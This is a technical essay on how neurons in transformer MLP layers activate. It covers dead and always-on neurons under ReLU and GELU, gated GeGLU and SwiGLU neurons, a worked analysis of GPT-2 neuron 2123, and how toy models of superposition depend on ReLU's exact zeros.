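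The first token can't explain the heavy tail in Zhou and Bordelon's model. They recorded activations at positions 255 and 1,023 of each text, and the pre-activations had a strongly heavy tail in all 16 cases. The remaining explanations are rare features and differences of scale, and the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Balogh's study gives some evidence that neurons in GPT-2 Small differ in scale. One neuron in the last layer has an average activation of 0.79, compared with 0.28 for a GELU neuron with N(0, 1) pre-activations. On the 11.3% of tokens where neuron 2123 is above 1.0, that neuron and four others account for 54% of the layer's output norm. The five neurons are far larger than the rest on those tokens, but standardizing each neuron's activations would not remove the whole effect, because neuron 2123, at least, is much smaller on other tokens. Output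 norm also depends on the length of a neuron's output weight vector, so a neuron with ordinary activations can have a large output norm.

Balogh then set groups of neurons to zero and measured perplexity over 204,800 tokens. Removing the five large neurons, which rank first by norm, raised perplexity only from 31.79 to 31.86. Removing ten others, which account for 23% of the output norm on the same tokens, raised it to 32.20. According to Balogh, removing the five has less effect because they add a nearly constant push towards common words such as "the" and "in", and the residual stream already supplies most of that push.

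## Which neurons are almost never on, and which almost always?

A neuron's activation frequency is the share of tokens on which its activation exceeds a stated threshold. For a ReLU neuron, the natural threshold is zero, because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream. A ReLU neuron that never exceeds zero on a text is dead, meaning that deleting it would not change the model's output on that text. GELU has no threshold below which a neuron always adds nothing, so a GELU neuron can seem dead, or always on, for several different reasons.

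### Dead neurons in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, court opinions, medical abstracts and other sources. For each token, they recorded only whether each neuron was zero, and they called a neuron dead if it was zero on every token.

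In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons were on less often. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the other neurons were also on least often.

A neuron that is never on in 20 million tokens may still respond to something. If the tokens were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the neuron is on less than about once in 7 million tokens. A neuron for a rare surname could easily be on that rarely. Voita and colleagues do not determine how many of these neurons can never turn on and how many respond to patterns missing from their sample.

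They suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns such as words and short phrases. The number of these patterns is limited, so a wide layer can give many of them their own neuron. Later layers handle more concepts than they have neurons, so every neuron is in use. The living neurons in the early layers fit this account. In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons each respond to a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word, and to almost nothing else.

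OPT-350M is an exception because it has no dead neurons, even though it has to handle the same words as the smaller and larger models. Unlike them, it applies normalization after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. The number of simple patterns in language therefore can't be the only cause of dead neurons, and the placement of normalization may matter as much.

*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that some dead ReLU neurons come back during training. A dead neuron gets no gradient, so its own weights can't change, but the embeddings and attention layers below it can, and they change the inputs it receives. The paper counts a neuron as dead if it is silent for one batch, a much weaker condition than silence over 20 million tokens, so some of these neurons may only have been rarely active.

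Activation frequency also depends on the text positions sampled. Voita and colleagues found neurons that are on only at the first few positions. A neuron that is on only at the first four has a frequency of 0.2% in texts of 2,048 tokens and 4% in texts of 100. Many OPT neurons activate mostly on the token that marks the beginning of a text, so excluding it could make them look nearly dead. Gurnee and colleagues found similar position-dependent neurons in the early layers of GPT-2, so the same problem would affect counts for GELU models.

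### Three kinds of inactive-looking neuron

With GELU, a neuron whose activation barely changes can be in one of three places. It can lie so far to the left that its output is negligible, sit at the bottom of the dip, or stay on the right, where GELU is almost a straight line. Three Gaussian examples show the differences:

| Pre-activations | Positive | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Average slope of GELU |
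|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(−6, 1) | one token in a billion | −0.00003 | 0.0006 | −0.00009 |
| N(−0.75, 0.01) | practically never | −0.168 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| N(3, 0.25) | all but one in a billion | 2.99 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

The neuron at −6 is the closest equivalent of a dead ReLU neuron, and one could delete it without any noticeable effect.

The neuron at −0.75 is never positive either, so it would count as dead under the rule used for OPT. But it adds about −0.168 times its output weights to the residual stream at every token. The layer's output bias could supply this constant instead. If we count a neuron as on whenever its activation is more than 0.1 from zero, this neuron is always on.

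The neuron with pre-activations around 3 outputs them almost unchanged. It carries information about the input, but only as a linear map, which a layer without a nonlinearity could also compute.

### What "GELU prevents dead neurons" means

The common claim that GELU prevents dead neurons is about gradients. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, and the gradient for its input weights and bias is proportional to the activation function's slope. Both are zero for a dead ReLU neuron. With GELU, they are zero only at isolated points, so training can in principle still update the neuron.

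For the neuron at 3, GELU's slope is about 1, so the gradient passes through almost unchanged. For the neuron at −6, the slope is on average about 10,000 times smaller. Adam can partly compensate for a tiny gradient, but not for a zero one, because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

In the dip, a neuron's output weights get a usable gradient because the activation is about −0.17, but the activation hardly varies, so these weights can learn little that a bias couldn't. The input weights get no gradient at the minimum itself, where the slope is zero. The slope is −0.08 at a pre-activation of −1 and +0.13 at −0.5, so a neuron whose pre-activation moves around the minimum gets some gradient for its input weights, but the slope changes sign each time the pre-activation crosses the minimum.

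A nonzero gradient makes recovery possible but doesn't ensure it, because to the left of GELU's minimum the gradient can push a neuron's pre-activation further below zero. Suppose the pre-activation is −3 and a higher activation would reduce the loss on some token. Lowering the pre-activation raises the activation from −0.004 towards zero, so gradient descent lowers the pre-activation. It raises the pre-activation only on tokens where a lower activation would reduce the loss, and the pre-activation then reaches GELU's minimum before it can become positive.

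We can't infer from this what a trained model contains. Its weights are fixed, so a neuron whose input to GELU is −6 contributes as little as a dead ReLU neuron, even if training could once have changed its weights. It may even output exactly zero, because in 32-bit arithmetic the usual formula for Φ(x), ½(1 + erf(x/√2)), rounds to zero when x is below about −5.5.

### Counts in trained models

There seems to be no published count of near-dead neurons in GPT-2, Pythia or BERT that states its threshold. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what single neurons in language models represent, gives indirect evidence that highly negative pre-activations are common. It often plots pre-activations instead of GELU outputs because highly negative pre-activations create an enormous spike around zero in histograms of the outputs. A neuron that is on for 1% of tokens would also produce such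 a spike, so the spike doesn't show that any neuron is always off.

The closest counts are for vision transformers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) calls a neuron dead if its highest activation on a set of test images is below 0.01. In one late layer of each model, 5.27% and 6.57% of the neurons were dead in two vision transformers, and all of them were dead in a third, ViT-L/16. The convolutional networks in the same comparison had no dead neurons.

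This rule has no lower limit, so in a GELU model it counts every neuron whose pre-activation always stays below about 0.02, including neurons that vary within the negative region. The evidence is better for ViT-L/16. Removing its last layer didn't change classification accuracy, so the neurons in that layer contributed nothing useful to the task, whatever their outputs were. There is no such test for the 5% to 7% of neurons counted in the other two models, and some of those could be affecting the result through their negative outputs.

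A count for GPT-2 would be more informative if it used the standard deviation of each neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector. That product is near zero for any neuron that a bias could replace, whether the neuron's input stays far below zero or close to the point where GELU reaches its minimum. Each neuron's highest activation would still be worth reporting, because a neuron that responds to one very rare word can have a tiny standard deviation but matter a great deal when the word appears.

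### Neurons that subtract their input

Gurnee and colleagues compared how often each neuron in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M is on with the cosine similarity of its input weights u and output weights v. They found a pattern that they say they don't fully understand. They measured how often a neuron is on by the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random vectors with 768 entries have a cosine similarity of about 0, give or take 0.04.

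Almost all the neurons that activated very often had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. The cosines between input and output weights stayed roughly between −0.8 and 0.8.

If such a neuron is in GELU's linear range, we can work out what it does. Its activation is then about the same as its pre-activation, so it adds

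a · v ≈ (u · r + b) · v

to the residual stream, where r is the normalized vector of the token and b is the bias. Because v points away from u, the neuron reduces the stream's component along u, and it takes away more when that component is larger.

For example, suppose u has length 1, v has length 0.5, the cosine between them is −0.8, and b is 4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that normalization leaves the token's vector unchanged. Each unit of activation then changes the vector's component along u by −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4.

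| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component along u, before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Activation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Change along u | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Component along u, after | −0.4 | −2.2 | 1.8 |

The neuron shrinks the difference between the two tokens by 40%. Its bias also shifts both tokens by −1.6, which the layer's output bias could cancel. In general, the neuron multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.8 · |u| · |v|, so larger weights would remove or reverse it. In a real layer, one also has to divide |u| · |v| by the scale that normalization removes from the token's vector.

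The cosine between u and v is −0.8, so v also has a part perpendicular to u that is 60% as long as v. In the example, this part moves the stream by 1.8 for the first token and 0.9 for the second, so some of the difference the neuron removes along u reappears in another direction. Other neurons in the layer could cancel it there, but we can't tell whether they do from a single neuron's weights.

The derivation assumes that always-on neurons stay in GELU's linear range, but Gurnee and colleagues counted activations above zero, and a neuron can be above zero on every token without being in that range. Between pre-activations of 0 and 1, GELU's slope rises from 0.5 to 1.08. A neuron that stays there still subtracts part of its input, but the fraction depends on the token. Distinguishing the two cases would require the mean and spread of each always-on neuron's pre-activations.

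These frequent neurons also had small excess correlations, meaning they did not recur across training seeds. The linear range may be the reason. If several neurons in a layer are always linear, their combined output is a linear function of the input, which can be divided among them in many ways. Two training runs could learn the same function but divide it differently, so their individual neurons would not match. The test for recurrence may also have missed some matches, because it favours neurons with long tails.

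Neurons that aren't always on can also remove part of the input. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) uses the term "depletion" for neurons that reduce the direction they detect, and notes that in GPT-2 they are mostly in earlier layers. Voita and colleagues projected the output weights of OPT's neurons onto the vocabulary and found that more than 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens write in a direction that points away from the tokens they detect. These neurons are off nearly all the time and remove a token's identity only where that token occurs, whereas an always-on neuron shrinks the same direction at every token.

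### Neuron 2123

Neuron 2123, in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, is on for 70.9% of tokens at a threshold of 0.1 but for 11.3% at 1.0. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh places the larger of the two humps in the neuron's activation distribution near 0.3, which would explain the difference.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, gives other figures for the same neuron, model and text collection. There, the activation is above 0.01 on 13.1% of tokens, above 0.1 on 11.3%, above 0.5 on 7.9% and above 1.0 on 6.2%. If only 13.1% of activations are above 0.01, most can't be near 0.3.

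*Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as on when the absolute value of its activation is above 0.1, while *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* counts only positive activations above 0.1. The difference between the two rates should therefore be the share of tokens on which the activation is below −0.1. The comparison below includes three neurons from the same layer that are usually on. For neurons 2928 and 2600, the first rate follows from the published counts of tokens on which they or neuron 2123 were on.

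| Neuron | Above 0.1 | More than 0.1 from zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2928 | 87.2% | 91.4% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 78.3% | 88.4% | 10.1 |
| 2600 | 56.8% | 79.2% | 22.4 |
| 2123 | 11.3% | 70.9% | 59.6 |

The second rate is higher in every row, as expected if the difference consists of negative outputs. In that case, neuron 2123 would be in GELU's dip on roughly 60% of tokens, with a pre-activation between about −1.5 and −0.25. Its activation would be between −0.1 and 0.01 on another 27% and between 0.01 and 1.0 on 7%, and it is above 1.0 on the remaining 6%.

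This reading doesn't explain the hump near 0.3, because GELU's negative outputs never get that far from zero. It also doesn't explain the claim that 11.3% of activations are above 1.0. The lower figure of 6.2% has better support. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* also splits its tokens into eight groups and reports how often the neuron exceeds 0.1 in each. These frequencies average 11.3%, so the other paper may have reported that percentage with the wrong threshold. A histogram of this neuron's signed activations would settle the matter, and anyone can make one because GPT-2's weights are public.

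If the signed figures are right, the neuron still has two regimes, but the larger one is below zero. The neuron counts as on for 11% of tokens by signed value and 71% by absolute value. Raising the absolute threshold from 0.1 to 0.17 would bring the rate back to between 8% and 11%, because GELU's outputs never go below −0.17.

The seven usually-on neurons that Balogh identified in this layer, including the three in the comparison, are on less often at higher thresholds. Their average frequency falls from 79.2% at a threshold of 0.01 to 50.9% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 1.0. Their activations are therefore mostly below 1, where GELU is still curved, so we can't assume that they act as linear maps, though the always-on neurons in early layers may.

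How often the seven neurons are on also depends on the kind of token. Balogh fitted the best linear approximation to the whole layer and ranked the tokens by its error. On the quarter of tokens with the smallest error, each of the seven was on between 75% and 99% of the time, and neuron 2123 was on 0.4% of the time. On the 5% with the largest error, the seven were on between 16% and 26% of the time, and neuron 2123 was on 80.7% of the time. Neurons 2 and 2123 were on together for 18,259 of about 500,000 tokens, compared with the 44,200 expected if they were independent.

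Balogh calls neuron 2123 an "exception handler" because of this pattern, but setting its activation to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, both on the tokens where it is usually off and on those where it is usually on.

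## What changes when the neuron is gated?

In most recent open language models, each neuron has two input weight vectors, w and u, instead of one. If r is again the token's normalized vector and v the neuron's output weights, a gated neuron with GELU computes

g = w · r

p = u · r

a = GELU(g) · p

and adds a · v to the residual stream. The gate's pre-activation is g. The second projection, p, does not pass through any nonlinearity. In Gemma 3 4B, each of the three weight vectors has 2,560 entries, and each of the 34 layers has 10,240 neurons.

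According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU, and the most common kind is SwiGLU, which uses SiLU as its gate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists SiLU gates for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5. Mistral and OLMo use them too. Gemma 2, 3 and 4 use GeGLU, the version with GELU, and compute GELU by its tanh approximation.

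Gating removes the lower limit of −0.17. At g = −0.75 the gate's output is still −0.17, but multiplying it by p = 10 gives an activation of −1.7. A positive g allows much lower activations, such as about −30 when g = 3 and p = −10. AdaLog adds 0.17 to make every activation positive, but no constant can do that for a gated neuron.

### Four combinations of signs

GELU and SiLU keep the sign of their input, so the signs of g and p determine the sign of the activation:

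| Gate g | Projection p | Activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | g = 3, p = 10 gives 30 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | g = 3, p = −10 gives −30 |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | g = −0.75, p = 10 gives −1.7 |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | g = −0.75, p = −10 gives 1.7 |

A gated neuron with a large negative activation is strongly on and subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, whereas a plain GELU neuron with a negative activation is off or close to its threshold.

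*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) counts how often each combination of gate and projection signs occurs for every neuron of OLMo-7B, which has SiLU gates, on just over 20 million tokens. It releases the counts as a dataset but discusses the frequencies for only one neuron, number 9634 in the last layer. That neuron's gate is positive and its projection negative on 67.7% of tokens. Both are negative on 17.3%, and the projection is positive on the remaining 15.0%.

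Gerstner and Schütze expected a different result, because this neuron's w and u point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.72. If the token vectors were Gaussian, centred on zero and equally spread in all directions, g and p would have the same sign on 75% of tokens, and the combination that dominates would occur on only 12%. But p is negative on 85% of tokens, so its distribution must be centred well below zero. The position of the distribution matters as much here as it does for a plain neuron, and the angle between the weights does not reliably predict how often each sign combination occurs.

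We can't infer from one neuron how common the four combinations are in general. Averaging the released counts over all 352,256 neurons would give how common each one is in OLMo-7B.

The rarer combinations can still matter. Neuron 9634's output weights are closely aligned with the word "again". When both g and p are negative, its largest activations come where "again" is a likely next word, for example after "once", and the neuron makes that word more likely. These activations reach at most 1.58, while the neuron's extremes over all tokens are 3.48 and −5.12, so someone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss them. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28, so reaching 1.58 with a negative gate requires a projection of at least 5.7 in absolute value. The example is consistent with Kong and colleagues' finding that clamping negative gate values damages the model, but Gerstner and Schütze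 did not remove these activations to test their effect.

### The sign and scale are conventions

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, an earlier paper by Gerstner and Schütze, reports extremes of 5.12 and −3.48 for neuron 9634. The signs are reversed, but the neuron is the same. Reversing the signs of both u and v also reverses the sign of the activation a, so the neuron's output, a · v, is unchanged.

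The sign of a gated neuron's skewness is therefore arbitrary. Averaging skewness over a gated layer's neurons means little unless one first fixes the signs by some rule or takes absolute values. The sign is not arbitrary for a plain GELU neuron, because GELU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

The scale is arbitrary too, as it is for a ReLU neuron. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 makes every activation ten times larger without changing the model's output, so a fixed threshold such as 0.1 does not mean the same thing for every neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski had a related problem when they kept only the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations in a layer. The smallest activation kept grew about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3, so they selected a fixed number of neurons per layer instead of using one threshold for all layers. Unlike Gemma 3, Qwen 3 does not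 normalize the output of each MLP layer.

### What would Gaussian inputs give?

Suppose g and p are independent and both follow N(0, 1). Numerical integration gives the following comparison with a plain GELU neuron:

| | Plain, z from N(0, 1) | Gated, g and p from N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 50% |
| Within 0.1 of zero | 23% | 46% |
| Below −0.17 | 0% | 19% |
| Mean | 0.282 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.588 | 0.652 |
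| Skewness | 1.8 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | 3.1 | 18.6 |

The gated activation is symmetric because the projection p is equally likely to be positive or negative. More of its values lie near zero because either p or the GELU output can be small, and its tails are heavier because both can be large at once. If p were always 1, the neuron would be a plain one. A gated neuron whose projection rarely changes sign should therefore have a one-sided distribution, much like a plain neuron.

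### Two-sided tails in Gemma 3

Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the activations of single neurons in Gemma 3 4B have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. A mixture of Laplace distributions fits their histogram of neuron 4865 in layer 22 better than a Gaussian does. A Laplace distribution has a pointed peak and tails that decay more slowly than a Gaussian's.

Two Gaussian projections would also produce this shape. The density of their gated product is infinite at zero, and its excess kurtosis is 18.6, compared with 3 for a Laplace distribution. The histogram is therefore weak evidence that g or p is heavy-tailed, or that the neuron has learned to detect something rare. To find out, one would have to measure the two projections separately, as one would measure the pre-activation of a plain neuron.

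Large positive and large negative activations are about equally common, and both arise mostly when the gate is positive. The second finding is almost unavoidable because GELU never falls below about −0.17, so with a negative gate, an activation of 1 or −1 requires a projection of at least 5.9 in absolute value. In the Gaussian example, half the tokens have a negative gate, but they contribute only 2% of the summed squared activations.

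The balance between positive and negative is less certain, because the plot of g against p also shows only neuron 4865. In four of the six OLMo neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely in their earlier paper, the largest activation on one side of zero is five to six times the largest on the other. They chose the six from the last four layers for strongly promoting or suppressing particular words, so this sample isn't typical either. The two papers also measure different things, since a neuron could have equally many large positive and negative values and still have its single largest value far out on one side.

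### The sum and the difference of two directions

A strongly active plain neuron responds to one direction, given by its input weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a strongly active gated neuron does so too, but that the direction depends on the sign of the activation. The argument has three steps:

1. When g is large, GELU(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately g · p.
2. The gradient of g · p with respect to the token's vector r is p · w + g · u. This is the direction in which the activation rises fastest.
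3. If p is about as large as g, the gradient points along u + w. If p is about as large as g but negative, it points along u − w.

A simple identity leads to the same conclusion:

g · p = ¼ · [(p + g)² − (p − g)²]

Here p + g is the token's component along u + w, and p − g is its component along u − w. At g = p = 3, p + g is 6 and p − g is 0, so the product is 9. At g = 3 and p = −3, p + g is 0 and p − g is −6, so the product is −9. At g = p = −3, the gate is nearly closed, so the actual activation is about 0.01 rather than the 9 that the identity gives. The neuron therefore responds to u + w but not to the opposite direction.

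The third step assumes that g and p are about equally large in absolute value. For independent Gaussian projections with the same spread, that assumption becomes more likely to hold as the activation grows. An activation of 9 could come from g = p = 3 or from g = 6 and p = 1.5, but the first pair has about 25,000 times the probability density.

To check the approximation, Shabalin and Piotrowski averaged the gradient's direction over the strong activations of 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22. The averages roughly matched the predicted sum and difference, but the gradients at individual activations can still point in different directions. If w and u are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient is 18 degrees away from u + w at g = 4 and p = 2, and 34 degrees away at g = 5 and p = 1.

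The approximation also depends on the scale of u, which is arbitrary. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 changes the direction of u + w without changing what the neuron does. The sum is a good description only if training leaves g and p with similar spreads. The sum and the difference of w and u are nearly perpendicular only if w and u have similar lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that they are nearly perpendicular because w and u are, but if u were twice as long as w, the cosine between the sum and the difference would be 0.6 even with w and u exactly perpendicular.

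Gerstner and Schütze describe much the same geometry as "double checking". In 12 gated models, they found that most neurons have nearly perpendicular w and u, and in their case studies the two often seem to test for the same concept. Perpendicular vectors can do this because a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The neuron has a strong positive response only when g and p are both positive, which is a quarter of the plane that w and u span. A plain neuron is on in half of that plane. The gated neuron's negative activations can respond to something unrelated, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one per sign, when they build replacement models from neurons.

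### What carries over from plain GELU neurons?

Magnitude is still concentrated in few activations. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained two small language models with SiLU gates and measured how much comes from gate pre-activations above 0.88:

| Model size | Share of gate pre-activations | Share of squared gate outputs | Share of squared activations |
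|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2.7% | 34% | 49% |
| 30 million parameters | 5.0% | 51% | 55% |

The last two columns differ, so p is not independent of the gate. It tends to be larger where the gate is strongly open. This could be because p and the gate respond to the same tokens, or because some neurons have larger weights than others.

As with GELU's negative region, whether a model needs these few large values depends on whether it can adapt to their removal. Suppressing the gate's positive tail in the trained models raised the loss by up to 0.40 in the smaller one and 0.96 in the larger, a substantial increase given that the larger model's loss with the ordinary gate was 3.55. But when Ge and colleagues trained the same models from the start with a gate that peaks at 0.88 and then falls to zero, the loss changed by only about 0.1%. Both models are tiny by current standards,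 so the results may not hold for Gemma or Llama.

In GPT-2 and Pythia, neurons with opposed input and output weights tend to activate more often, and this seems to hold for gated neurons too. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the cosine of u and v and the share of tokens on which the gate is positive. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed weights are mostly in early layers, whereas in all 12 gated models the median cosine of u and v is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

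But when the gate is always on, in GELU's linear range, the neuron computes g · p, so it is no longer linear. If the token's components along both w and u double, the activation quadruples.

A gated neuron can still be almost dead if its gate stays far below zero, since even a projection of 10 leaves the activation tiny. A plain neuron that stays at GELU's minimum adds the same vector for every token, so a bias could replace it. But if a gated neuron's gate stays at that minimum, the neuron adds about −0.17 · p · v, which changes from token to token with the projection p.

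The product itself is still almost never exactly zero, but some of the newest models reintroduce exact zeros by running only part of each layer. Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their experts, or groups of neurons, at each token. Based on the layer sizes that Shabalin and Piotrowski list, with eight selected experts and one shared expert, about 8.4% of a layer's neurons run at any token in Gemma and 3.5% in Qwen, and the rest contribute exactly zero. How often a neuron activates in these models therefore depends on how often the model selects the neuron's expert as well as on the neuron's own gate.

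## Which assumptions of ReLU toy models fail?

Much of the theory of superposition comes from toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial data. Researchers generate the data, so unlike with GPT-2, they know exactly which features, or properties of the input, the network should represent. But toy models rely on simplifying assumptions: feature values are never negative, are usually exactly zero, vary independently and stay below 1, and a neuron that is off always outputs the same number.

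### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained the best-known examples. Their main model compresses n feature values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

1. Set each feature value xᵢ to zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise draw it uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute h = Wx. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i.
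3. Compute the reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with one output and one bias per feature.
4. Train W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature.

The vector h resembles the residual stream, and each output resembles a neuron that reads one feature from it. Before ReLU, output i is

|Wᵢ|² · xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) · xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features j. This sum is the interference. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a model that stores five features in them can't avoid it. Without ReLU, interference always costs more than the extra features are worth, and the model stores only m features. With ReLU and sparse enough features, it stores more. When five equally important features are each active on 5% of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon.

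Suppose these directions have length 1 and one feature has the value 1. Its two neighbours in the pentagon receive interference of 0.31, and the other two features receive −0.81. ReLU turns −0.81 into zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the positive interference, but it would lower the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69. Training produces a compromise, with slightly negative biases and somewhat longer directions.

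Negative biases add little error because most inputs, 77% in this example, have no active feature. On these inputs, output i is ReLU(bᵢ), which is zero for any negative bias. With GELU, a bias of −0.31 would instead give an output of −0.12.

### The toy model with GELU

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The model can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can give them opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. For directions of length 1 and no biases, the average squared error when exactly one feature is active, summed over both outputs, is:

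| Output function | One feature stored | Antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| ReLU | 0.167 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.176 | 0.038 |

Storing both features doubles the linear model's error but reduces the GELU model's error by 78%. Superposition therefore only requires a function that makes negative interference small enough, even if it isn't exactly zero.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to compare ways of reading features back. As the features become rarer, ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. By the calculation above, GELU leaves about 11% unexplained. If the network multiplies GELU's input by 10 and divides its output by 10, only about 0.02% remains unexplained, because the dip becomes ten times shallower and narrower.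 A transformer can do this by giving a neuron larger input weights and smaller output weights, but the toy model can't because nothing comes after its activation function.

### Computing with ANDs

Elhage and colleagues also studied computing with features, which is harder than storing them. They trained 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With GELU, the same sum is x · (2Φ(x) − 1), which gives 0.19 at x = 0.5 but 2.99 at x = 3, so GELU again approximates |x| well if the inputs are large enough.

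Exact zeros matter more in theoretical constructions, which have to work for every allowed input. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, design a ReLU network that computes many logical ANDs at once. Each AND takes two features that are either 0 or 1 and outputs 1 only if both are 1. A single neuron can compute it from x + y − 1:

| x | y | x + y − 1 | ReLU | GELU |
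|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

To compute m′ ANDs, the whole network needs only √m′ · log m′ neurons, up to a constant factor, provided that only a few input features are active at a time. Its inputs and outputs are also in superposition, so the neurons receive interference. The proof needs ReLU's exact zeros to remove the small noise left over from this interference. The output is then exact, so such networks can be stacked to any depth. GELU would pass some of the noise to the next layer, and the proof would need a bound on how much accumulates.

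Adler and Shavit also prove that, for problems of this kind, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, whatever the activation function.

The layers in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) also use ReLU, but they allow a small error each time they read a feature, which seems more compatible with GELU. According to Adler and Shavit, this construction needs about m′^(2/3) neurons to compute m′ ANDs. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a million ANDs would take 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000.

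### Newer toy models

Toy models from 2025 and 2026 relax some of the original assumptions but mostly keep ReLU. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use separate weights to compress and recover the features, and let each output depend on several features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies how the error falls as the model grows, with up to 10,240 features. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies how quickly the error falls during training.

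*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarizes a dispute about whether small trained networks compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network of width 50 to compute ReLU of 100 sparse features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that this network mostly exploits a mixing term in the setup rather than computing in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then found that the network does compute in superposition if training minimizes the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

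The choice of loss would also matter for GELU. An error of 0.15 adds 1/44 as much to a squared loss as an error of 1 does, but only about 1/2,000 as much to a fourth-power loss. Training with a fourth-power loss would therefore push a network less strongly away from GELU's small negative outputs.

There seems to be no published toy model of superposition with GELU outputs. The nearest experiment is in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which trains a small MLP on modular addition. With GELU, the network reached 99.9% accuracy and learned the same algorithm as with ReLU. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) develops its theory with ReLU, because ReLU has a clear switching point, but runs its experiments with GELU. These results suggest that a smooth activation function need not change what a network learns, but neither paper tests whether a network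 can store more features than it has dimensions.

### A whole layer of absent features

The error from one GELU neuron is small, so how the errors add up across a layer matters more. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 Small detects one feature, and that feature is absent. The neuron's bias is −1, and interference from other features adds Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, so its pre-activation follows N(−1, 0.09). If the neuron's input weight vector had length 1, this much interference would come from about 70 other active features of size 1, in random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream.

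ReLU outputs exactly zero on more than 99.9% of such tokens. GELU outputs about −0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.024. If all 3,072 neurons in the layer were in this state and varied independently, the typical length of the variation would be 0.024 × √3072 ≈ 1.3, as large as one neuron firing with an activation of 1.3. This excludes the average of −0.15, which a bias can absorb. More negative means give:

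| Pre-activation | Mean GELU output | Standard deviation | Variation over 3,072 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(−1, 0.09) | −0.147 | 0.024 | 1.3 |
| N(−2, 0.09) | −0.050 | 0.026 | 1.4 |
| N(−3, 0.09) | −0.006 | 0.005 | 0.3 |

Lowering the mean pre-activation from −1 to −2 shrinks the average output but not its variation, because GELU is about equally steep at both points. The variation nearly vanishes only at −3, beyond the dip. A bias of −1 is enough for a ReLU neuron to have almost none, since it is more than three times the standard deviation of the interference, but a GELU neuron's mean pre-activation must also be below a dip of fixed width.

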